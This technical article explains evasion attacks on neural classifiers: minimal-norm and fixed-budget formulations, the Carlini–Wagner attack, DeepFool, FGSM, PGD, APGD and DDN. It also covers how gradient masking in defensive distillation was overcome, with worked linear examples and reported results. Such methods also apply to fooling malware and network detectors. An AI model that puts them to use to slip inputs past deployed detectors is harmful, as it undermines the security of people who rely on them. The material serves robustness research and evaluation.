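# Gradient-based and stochastic evasion attacks on neural classifiers

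## The minimal perturbation problem and the two ways to search

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In the best-known cases, the attacker alters the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the copy. Other targets include speech recognition, video, text, malware detectors and network monitoring, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

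Most of these attacks search for a small change to the input that makes the classifier err, a goal that can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. Gradient-based attacks compute how the model's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel and use this to choose how to change the image. Stochastic attacks try random changes and keep the ones that help.

### Scores, margin and size

A neural classifier is a function that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns C scores, one for each class. For an image the d numbers are pixel intensities, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. (The scores f₁(x), …, f_C(x) are also known as logits.)

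Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is large when that probability is low. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, and it can also compute the derivative with respect to each input value. An attacker leaves the parameters fixed and uses the input derivatives, which together form the gradient at the input.

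For an attacker the most convenient summary of the scores is the margin:

M(x) = (score of the true class y) − (highest score of any other class).

The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The points where it equals zero form the decision boundary. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) write the attacker's objective as the margin with its sign reversed.

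The perturbation δ is the difference between the changed input and the original, and an ℓp norm, written ‖δ‖ₚ, measures its size. Four norms are in common use. Take a perturbation of three pixel values, δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0). Its ℓ0 size is 2, the number of components that change. Its ℓ1 size is 0.7, the sum of the changes without their signs. Its ℓ2 size is 0.5, the ordinary Euclidean length, and its ℓ∞ size is 0.4, the largest single change. (ℓ0 is not a norm in the strict sense, but everyone calls it one.)

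The choice of distance measure affects what the attack looks like. Biggio and Roli describe ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on images as a faint blur over all the pixels, and ℓ1 attacks as salt-and-pepper noise, where a few pixels change a lot. The four measures are easy to compute, but they are only stand-ins for what a person would notice. Outside images, the natural measure may be something else, such as the number of words a spammer can alter before the message stops making sense.

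### Two statements of the problem

The minimal-norm problem asks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to M(x + δ) < 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

The last condition keeps every pixel value valid. This version is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as success; a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class.

The fixed-budget problem sets a limit ε on the size in advance and asks how far the margin can fall within it:

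minimise M(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

If the lowest reachable margin is negative, the attack succeeds at that budget.

Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to attack nonlinear classifiers, and they stated the problem differently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) wanted to evade malware detectors and posed the fixed-budget problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the minimal-norm problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* because they wanted to understand what deep image networks had learned.

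Biggio and colleagues assumed that a sensible attacker uses the whole perturbation budget to be misclassified with confidence, because a defender can stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold a little. Biggio and Roli still hold that minimal perturbations are good for studying how sensitive a model is, while maximum-confidence attacks are better for judging its security. This is a fair point about attackers' motives, but the two problems give the same information about how far each input lies from an error, because a binary search over ε turns one into the other.

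If r is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, an adversarial example exists within any budget ε larger than r and none exists within a smaller one, so binary search over ε can find r. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. The search starts with a budget R known to be large enough and solves the fixed-budget problem at R/2. If this finds an adversarial example, r lies in the lower half of the range, and otherwise it lies in the upper half. Each further round halves the range again, so ten rounds shrink it by a factor of 1,024. For an ℓ∞ attack on pixels between 0 and 1, that determines r to within 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The search needs ten runs of the attack, where a minimal-norm method would need one. Conversely, once r is known, so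 is the answer to the fixed-budget problem for every ε.

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under any perturbation of size up to ε. The minimal perturbation sizes for a test set give robust accuracy at every ε, while a fixed-budget attack gives it only at the ε tested. Suppose five test images have minimal sizes of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, where 0 means that the model misclassified the unperturbed image. Robust accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0, 60% at ε = 0.3 and 20% at ε = 0.5.

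Comparing models at a single point on these curves can be misleading. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, drew such curves for 30 models trained to resist attack and found pairs whose curves cross, with one model leading at the standard benchmark's budget and the other at larger budgets.

### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

Most of the theory on exact solutions concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is on when its input is positive, and passes that input through. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and finding the smallest perturbation in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ is a routine calculation. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

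Well-designed solvers rule out most patterns without checking them individually, but no known method avoids the growth in the worst case. Weng and colleagues cite a proof that checking robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an algorithm that did it in time polynomial in the size of the network could also be used to solve a vast class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. They add that even approximating the answer is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the minimum ℓ1 perturbation within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that finding the worst perturbation within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, which means searching inside a box, is also NP-hard for ReLU networks.

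These theorems concern worst cases. A particular trained network might be easier, and experience suggests that it often is, up to a point. In 2017 Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take a few hours on a single input to a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Solvers have improved greatly since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports on a contest among programs that try either to prove that no adversarial example exists within a budget or to produce one. Its main track included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. But the contest's vision transformers, a now common type of image network, had been cut down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, a single brightness step. The contest also included a network of 138 million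 parameters, though some of its tasks allowed changes to only one pixel. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the choice as one between approximate bounds and more computation.

So in practice researchers run attacks. Szegedy and colleagues called the exact computation a hard problem and approximated it with a penalty method that trades perturbation size against loss. An attack can only give an upper bound on the minimum perturbation. If it finds an adversarial example of size 0.5, the minimum is at most 0.5. A failed attack doesn't show that no adversarial example exists, because the search may have been poor. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses attacks this way, to get upper bounds on the distance from a point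 to the decision boundary.

The binary search has the same one-sided error. If a weak attack misses an existing adversarial example, the search moves into the wrong half of the range and returns a perturbation that is too large. It cannot return one that is too small, because every success is a real adversarial example. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. When two attacks disagree about an input, the smaller perturbation is the better estimate of the minimum, but the comparison doesn't show how much smaller the true minimum is. Verification methods can narrow this uncertainty by providing guaranteed lower bounds, which Weng and colleagues brought within a factor of two or three of the exact minimum on small networks.

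### A linear classifier by hand

The minimum is easy to find when the classifier's margin is linear. Suppose an input has two components and the margin is M(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, with M = 5 at that input. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the margin by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, so the attacker needs this sum to reach −5. (At exactly −5 the two scores tie, and a slightly longer step in the same direction produces the error.) If we ignore the pixel limits for now, the smallest perturbation that achieves this depends on the norm.

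| Norm | Smallest perturbation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | (−5/7, −5/7) | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −5/4) | 5/4 = 1.25 |

In ℓ2, the best move is directly opposite the weight vector (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so removing the margin of 5 takes a perturbation of size 5/5 = 1. In ℓ∞, only the largest single change counts, so the best move changes both components equally, and each unit of movement lowers the margin by 3 + 4 = 7. In ℓ1, a unit of change counts the same in either component, so all of it should go to the one with the larger weight. This move changes only one component, which is also the ℓ0 minimum.

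For a linear classifier, the ℓp size of the minimal perturbation equals the margin divided by the ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. So ℓ2 pairs with itself, and ℓ1 pairs with ℓ∞.

Pixel limits can change these minima. If the input is (1, 1) and values must stay between 0 and 1, the ℓ1 solution is infeasible because the second component cannot fall by 5/4. The attacker has to lower it by 1, which removes 4 from the margin, and lower the first component by 1/3 to remove the remaining 1. The ℓ1 minimum rises to 4/3 and the ℓ0 minimum to 2. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ solutions fit inside the limits and do not change.

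With more than two classes, each rival class has its own such boundary, and the nearest one is not always the runner-up's. If the runner-up trails by 4 points with a weight difference of length 2, its boundary is at distance 2, while a class that trails by 5 points with a weight difference of length 5 has its boundary at distance 1.

The gradient of a linear margin is the weight vector, which is the same at every point. A deep network's gradient varies with the input, but close to any given input the network behaves much like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient there. Attacks follow gradients because of this local approximation, and most take many steps because the approximation becomes less accurate as the input moves.

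### What the gradient is worth

An attacker who doesn't know the weights, and so can't compute the gradient, can pick a random direction and move along it, forwards or backwards, until the label changes. On a linear classifier, only the component of this movement along the weight vector changes the score. If θ is the angle between the chosen direction and the weight vector, the attacker must move a distance of r/|cos θ|, where r is the ℓ2 norm of the minimal perturbation.

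In high dimensions cos θ is nearly always tiny. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/√d along any fixed direction. A walk in a random direction must therefore be roughly √d times as long as the shortest one. For a CIFAR-10 image, √3,072 is about 55. For images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives a factor of about 400. The factor varies widely between directions. About a third of random directions require less than √d times the minimum distance, while the median direction requires more, around 82 times the minimum for CIFAR-10.

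Fawzi and colleagues proved that this also holds for real networks, which are not linear, when the decision boundary is flat enough. They define flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary while touching it at a given point. For a single random direction, this radius has to be more than 5d times the distance to the boundary, which is a severe condition. They had no good way to measure the radius directly on a deep network, so they tested the prediction instead.

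The test used a more general form of the result, in which the attacker searches for the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The theory then predicts a perturbation √(d/m) times the minimum size. On four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each, the measured sizes averaged only 4% to 10% above the prediction when m was a hundredth of d. For a single random direction, the paper shows an example picture but reports no averages. The networks were ordinary for their time and had no special training against attacks.

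Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same contrast on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% right.

A similar argument applies to the ℓ∞ norm. Moving every pixel by ε in the best direction lowers a linear margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, whereas random signs mostly cancel and shift it by about ε times the weights' Euclidean length. If the weights are random, the ratio of the first shift to the second is about 0.8√d, or 44 for CIFAR-10. If only one pixel has a nonzero weight, the ratio is 1, and random signs work half the time. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the linear analysis to these other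 kinds of noise, and therefore assumes a random weight vector to derive the √d factor.

Random search is still viable, and an attacker can improve on a blind walk by measuring how the margin responds along m random directions and combining them into the best direction they span. Where the model is close to linear, 31 measurements on a CIFAR-10 image cut the factor √(d/m) from 55 to about 10. These measurements require queries, each of which is one use of the target model. For gradient attacks, Scionis and colleagues count both forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. By that count, backpropagation computes the full gradient in two queries, while recovering it from scores alone, by changing one pixel value at a time, takes 3,073.

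### Two families, and what separates them

A gradient-based attack uses the exact derivative of a loss with respect to the input, computed by backpropagation. The best-known example is projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack. In the ℓ∞ form described in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), PGD starts from a randomly perturbed copy of the input and moves every pixel by the same small amount α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. It then clips the result so that no pixel lies more than ε from its original value, and repeats. Moving every pixel equally is the ℓ∞ solution of the linear example, recomputed at every step.

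A stochastic attack proposes random changes and learns from the model's outputs alone, with no backpropagation through the target.

The two families need different access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute anything, including gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. The outputs are either the score of each class (in a score-based attack) or only the predicted class (in a label-only attack, which Vassilev and colleagues call decision-based). Access can also fall in between, as when the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access to their target, but researchers assume it anyway, mainly to test a model against the worst case.

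Randomness is useful in white-box, gradient-based attacks as well as in black-box random search. PGD starts from a random point because a deep network's margin has many dips and flat stretches, and a descent from one starting point can get stuck before it crosses the boundary. Biggio and colleagues had noticed this problem in 2013. An easy remedy is to run the attack again from other random points and keep the best result.

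The work of Scionis and colleagues indicates how much random restarts help gradient-based attacks. They had an algorithm divide a budget of 12,000 queries among attacks from a pool of seven, all gradient-based, to find the smallest perturbations overall. Five of the seven support random restarts, and under ℓ∞ the algorithm gave 8,700 of the 12,000 queries to restarts.

The attacker's access to the model also does not always determine the search method. An attacker with only black-box access can train a surrogate model, run a gradient-based attack on it, and try the result on the real target, as Biggio and colleagues did in their first experiments. The pixel-by-pixel measurement described above requires only scores and involves no randomness. An attacker who has all the parameters may still prefer a stochastic attack, because some models have adversarial examples but gradients that are useless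 for finding them, a property known as gradient masking.

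## The Carlini–Wagner attack: one loss for size and error

Gradient descent can easily reduce the size of a perturbation, but it cannot directly enforce the minimal-norm problem's condition that the classifier errs, because the boundary of the region where a deep network errs has no simple formula. A standard remedy in optimisation is to replace this condition with a penalty for violating it. The attacker then minimises the sum of the perturbation's size and the penalty, with a constant c setting their relative weight.

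### The L-BFGS attack

The penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues takes its name from its optimiser, L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients. The version they used also keeps every variable within fixed bounds, so the pixels stay valid. For a chosen wrong class t, the attack minimises

c·‖δ‖₂ + (cross-entropy loss for class t at x + δ), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

Here c multiplies the size. A large c keeps the perturbation small but may leave the label unchanged, so the attacker solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. The result is an approximation because a neural network's loss is not convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. If it were convex, this procedure would find the true minimum.

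Cross-entropy is an awkward penalty because it keeps falling after the label has changed. In the linear example with margin 5 and weights (3, 4), treated as a two-class problem with the size term squared, the penalty for the wrong class is log(1 + e^M). The best perturbation ends on the boundary only when c = 1.25. With a larger c, it stops short of the boundary. With c = 0.5, it goes about 22% too far, because the extra confidence still reduces the loss by more than the extra distance adds.

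### A penalty that stops at the boundary

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which appeared at a security conference in 2017, replaced cross-entropy with a penalty that reaches zero as soon as the attack succeeds. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ).

For an untargeted attack, f is the margin, or zero if the margin is negative: f(x + δ) = max(M(x + δ), 0). Carlini and Wagner ran targeted attacks, where f is the amount by which the best other class outscores the target class, or zero if the target is ahead. The constant c now multiplies f, so a larger c puts more weight on causing the error. Once the target class scores highest, the attack minimises distance alone, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out.

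Carlini and Wagner chose this f after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 MNIST instances with randomly picked target classes. It succeeded on every instance, and its perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every instance, but its perturbations averaged 4.35. Three candidates that used the network's probabilities instead of its scores succeeded on only 44% to 55% of instances.

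The probabilities come from the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. On a clean image, a confident network gives the target class a probability near zero. The gradient of that probability is tiny at first and grows very quickly as the image nears the boundary. For one of the probability-based candidates, c had to average about a million before the attack could move away from the starting image, and a weight that large makes the size term negligible later in the attack. By contrast, Carlini and Wagner found that the target's score changes almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, so one value of c can suit the whole attack.

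Setting f = max(M, −κ) lets the attacker control how confident the error is, because the penalty keeps falling until the margin M reaches −κ. In the linear example, κ = 5 doubles the perturbation from size 1 to size 2. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 to find minimal perturbations and raised it to find adversarial examples that would also fool a second network.

### Keeping the pixels valid

Carlini and Wagner wanted to use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable and carries momentum from earlier steps. Adam has no built-in way to keep pixels within their valid range, and clipping the image after every step interferes with the momentum. If the clipping is done inside the loss function instead, a pixel variable far above 1 has zero gradient, so the optimiser gets no signal to bring it back into range.

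They solved this by optimising a new variable w for each pixel value and setting

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value lies between 0 and 1 for any w. A mid-grey value of 0.5 corresponds to w = 0, and 0.9 to w ≈ 1.1. Pixels near black or white change less for the same change in w. A small change in w moves a pixel at 0.99 only about 4% as far as one at 0.5, although Adam's adaptive steps partly compensate.

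The tanh variable matters less than the choice of f. In the same MNIST test, the average perturbation size was 3.47 with the tanh variable, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss.

Real images also store each value as one of 256 levels, so the attack must round its result. With perturbations this small, rounding can undo the misclassification. When it did, Carlini and Wagner restored it with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time, which never failed.

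### The search over c

The linear example shows what c does. Moving a distance s directly against the weight vector lowers the margin by 5s. The attack therefore minimises s² + c·(5 − 5s) up to the boundary at s = 1, and s² beyond it. Before the boundary, the minimum is at s = 2.5c.

| c | Size of the best perturbation | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
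| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Below c = 0.4, the attack fails however long the optimiser runs, because the sum of the two terms is lowest at a point the classifier classifies correctly. From 0.4 upwards, the minimum stays on the decision boundary.

For a linear margin m with a weight vector of length g, the threshold is c = 2m/g². An attacker cannot apply this formula directly to a deep network, because the gradient changes as the attack moves the input, but it suggests that the right c varies widely between images. If two images have the same margin but one has a gradient a tenth as long, that image needs c to be a hundred times larger. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, recorded the best c that the Carlini–Wagner attack found for each MNIST image. The values ran from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,000-fold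 range.

Choosing a huge c and skipping the search over c, as the table might suggest, would work on a linear classifier with a perfect optimiser. On a deep network, a large c makes the first steps greedy. They follow whatever direction lowers f fastest and almost ignore distance, so the attack can end at a part of the boundary far from the nearest one. When Carlini and Wagner varied c on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations.

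Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using a modified binary search. In the linear example, the search might try 1 (success), 0.5 (success), 0.25 (failure), 0.375 (failure) and 0.4375 (success), narrowing the range around 0.4. The smallest working c does not always give the best perturbation, but its perturbation was within 5% of the best found at any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

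Each trial value of c requires a full optimisation run. To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam steps for each. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, for a total of 400,000 queries per image and target. They could have avoided most of these queries, since Adam came within 5% of its final result within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

### Defensive distillation

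Carlini and Wagner used the attack to test defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had proposed the defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

The defender first trains a network while dividing its scores by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender then records the network's probabilities for every training image and trains a second network of the same design to reproduce them, again at temperature T. The defender resets the temperature to 1 when putting the second network into use.

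Papernot and colleagues took 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, which made 900 attempts per network. Their attack used gradients to choose up to 112 pixel values and set them to an extreme. At temperature T = 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature they tried. Distillation also shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which they took as a sign that the network had become smoother.

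Carlini and Wagner instead attributed the defense's apparent success to the size of the network's scores. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. On their MNIST network, the average sum of the ten scores' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature is set back to 1, the softmax turns these scores into a probability of almost exactly 1 for the top class. The other probabilities and the gradients become so small that 32-bit arithmetic often rounds them to zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the decision boundary stays where it was.

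This is an early case of gradient masking. To get past it, an earlier paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), scaled the scores back down before the softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Their new attack doesn't need this repair, because f uses the scores directly. By the linear formula, scores 100 times larger lower the required c by a factor of 100, and the search over c finds this smaller value. Carlini and Wagner trained their own distilled networks at T = 100, with the same architectures as Papernot and colleagues, and attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset. The most direct comparison is with their ℓ0 attack, which repeatedly runs the ℓ2 attack and excludes the pixels that contribute least.

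| Attack | Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, at most 112 values changed | ordinary | 95.89% success | 87.89% success |
| Original test, at most 112 values changed | distilled | 0.45% success | 5.11% success |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0, no limit | ordinary | 100%, 16 pixels on average | 100%, 13 pixels on average |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0, no limit | distilled | 100%, 19 pixels on average | 100%, 15 pixels on average |

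A 100% success rate means little by itself when the attack has no size limit, but the attacks here change far fewer than 112 values on average, even counting three colour values for each CIFAR-10 pixel. In ℓ2, distillation raised the average perturbation size from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner say the defence adds almost no value, which is a little harsh for the CIFAR-10 network, where the perturbation nearly doubled. Still, a size of 0.60 spread over 3,072 values is a typical change of less than three brightness levels out of 256.

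They also varied the temperature T from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The older attack failed more often as T rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported, but the average ℓ2 size of the new attack's perturbations was almost uncorrelated with T (−0.05). In another test, when they set κ to 40, all the adversarial examples they made against an ordinary network also fooled a distilled one. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a modified version.

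### DeepFool: stepping to a linearised boundary

An attacker can also avoid the constant c altogether. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treated the network as linear around the current point, computed the shortest step to the boundary of that linear classifier, took the step, and repeated until the label changed. With two classes, the step is

−M(x)·∇M(x) / ‖∇M(x)‖₂²,

where ∇M is the gradient of the margin. In the linear example this is −5·(3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), the exact minimum in a single step. With more classes, DeepFool computes the distance to each rival's linearised boundary and heads for the nearest. At the end it lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure that it crosses.

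DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps on the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image, while the L-BFGS attack took more than 50. DeepFool's perturbations were also slightly smaller. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), DeepFool has no targeted version.

DeepFool finds the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary when the boundary is flat, but it can find a larger one when the boundary curves. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point, but the method does not minimise the total distance from the original image. Suppose the margin after a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) is 1 − δ₁ − δ₁δ₂, and ignore the pixel limits. The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so DeepFool steps to (1, 0). The margin there is zero, so the search stops with a perturbation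 of size 1. But (0.72, 0.38) also reaches the boundary, with size 0.82.

A minimal ℓ2 perturbation must meet a smooth boundary at a right angle, but in this example DeepFool's perturbation meets it at 45 degrees. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, found the same fault on a CIFAR-10 network. They also found that DeepFool overshoots, since shrinking its perturbations by several per cent often left the image misclassified. To fix this, they project the perturbation onto the gradient direction at the boundary, which turns it towards a right angle, and then run DeepFool again from there. In the example, one round of this reduces the size from 1 to 0.85, and a second reduces it to 0.82. On CIFAR-10 the median size fell from 0.15 to 0.10, while gradient computations rose from 14 to 32.

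Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with DeepFool by attacking every wrong class and keeping the result for the easiest one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they sampled 100. Their perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 1.36 on MNIST, 0.17 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 2.11, 0.85, and 0.91 for DeepFool. The fivefold gap on CIFAR-10 looks too large. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues got a median of 0.15 from DeepFool on the same kind of network, so either Carlini and Wagner's own implementation of DeepFool performed poorly or a few very large perturbations raised the average. It is easier to believe that the Carlini–Wagner attack finds smaller perturbations, since it keeps reducing the size after finding an error, while DeepFool stops at the first one.

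### What the penalty buys and what it costs

The penalty approach finds small perturbations and can be adapted to different goals. The optimiser needs only the gradient of the total loss, so an attacker can replace f with any differentiable measure of success to run a targeted attack, cause a more confident error or attack a different kind of model.

The ℓ∞ norm is harder to use as the size term because it depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent reduces that change while another grows, then alternates between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold τ, and lowered τ by 10% each time all the changes were below it.

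The attack's main drawback is that it is slow. Carlini and Wagner reported that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no single image took more than a few minutes. This matters little to someone who wants to fool one classifier once, but it seriously hinders researchers who test many models or generate adversarial examples during training. Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet images with the Carlini–Wagner method, and less than 10 minutes with their own attack, which has no penalty term and found smaller perturbations. In the benchmark *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) allowed 2,000 passes per image and had to reduce the Carlini–Wagner attack's default settings to fit that limit. The attack finished outside the top five for ℓ2.

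A tight budget also makes c harder to choose, because each value tried leaves fewer steps for the others. An attacker cannot simply reuse values that worked before, because networks trained on adversarial examples often need a higher c than ordinary ones, as Rony and colleagues found. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) keeps the penalty but avoids the repeated runs by updating the penalty weight and the perturbation together at every step of a single run.

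## Fast Minimum-Norm attack: gradient steps with a moving size limit

The Carlini–Wagner attack needs its weight c because no simple formula describes the region where a deep network errs. The fixed-budget problem is easier because its main condition is a size limit, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and an attacker can shrink an oversized perturbation back to that limit with a little arithmetic. But a fixed limit does not lead to the smallest perturbation, so the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) moves the limit after every gradient step. FMN grew out of a line of fixed-budget attacks that began with a single-step attack.

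### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes the gradient of the loss once and sets

δ = ε·sign(gradient of the loss at x).

FGSM moves every pixel value by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. For a linear classifier, no perturbation within the same ℓ∞ budget does better. In the linear example with margin 5 and weights (3, 4), FGSM lowers both input components by ε, which reduces the margin by 7ε, so the attack succeeds when ε exceeds 5/7.

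FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass. In the 2014 tests, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that idea and found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The gradient at the starting point is therefore a poor guide along the line that FGSM follows, and a single long step can miss adversarial examples within the budget.

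Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio in 2016, and Madry and colleagues in 2017, instead used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. If a step exceeds the size limit, PGD projects the perturbation, which means replacing it with the nearest one that satisfies the limit. For an ℓ∞ limit, PGD does this by clipping each component of the perturbation.

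In *PDPGD*, Matyasko and Chau (2021) call PGD simple, fast and accurate, but point out that it does not minimise the perturbation's size and has to run again for every ε of interest. In the linear example, PGD with ε = 0.6 always fails, because it can remove at most 4.2 from the margin. With ε = 1 it succeeds, but it keeps lowering the margin to −2, using a perturbation of size 1 when about 0.71 would have been enough.

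### Setting the step size automatically

PGD also needs a step size. If the steps are too long, the attack jumps back and forth over the best point, and if they are too short, it runs out of iterations before reaching it. Matyasko and Chau tried seven step sizes for every budget ε, from ε down to ε/100.

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, adjusts its step size during the run. It starts with long steps and checks its progress at preset checkpoints. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

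APGD can use either cross-entropy or the difference of logits ratio (DLR) as its loss. DLR is based on the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by 100, which is roughly what defensive distillation does, leaves it unchanged.

An attacker can turn APGD into a minimal-norm attack with a binary search over ε. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* reports a test of this approach, using a targeted variant of APGD on three CIFAR-10 networks. The median ℓ2 perturbation size was 0.38, which no other attack in the comparison beat, but the search took about 5,300 forward and 5,300 backward passes per image.

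### DDN: one step per limit

A binary search spends a whole run on each value of ε, including values that turn out to be far from the right one. Rony and colleagues instead changed ε after every gradient step. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), works in ℓ2 and starts with ε = 1. Each iteration does the following:

1. Take a step of length α in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss.
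2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image is already misclassified, and by 1 + γ if it is not.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its length is exactly ε, then clip the pixels to their valid range.

The attack uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction. It sets the length according to whether the perturbation succeeds, so it has no penalty term to balance against the size.

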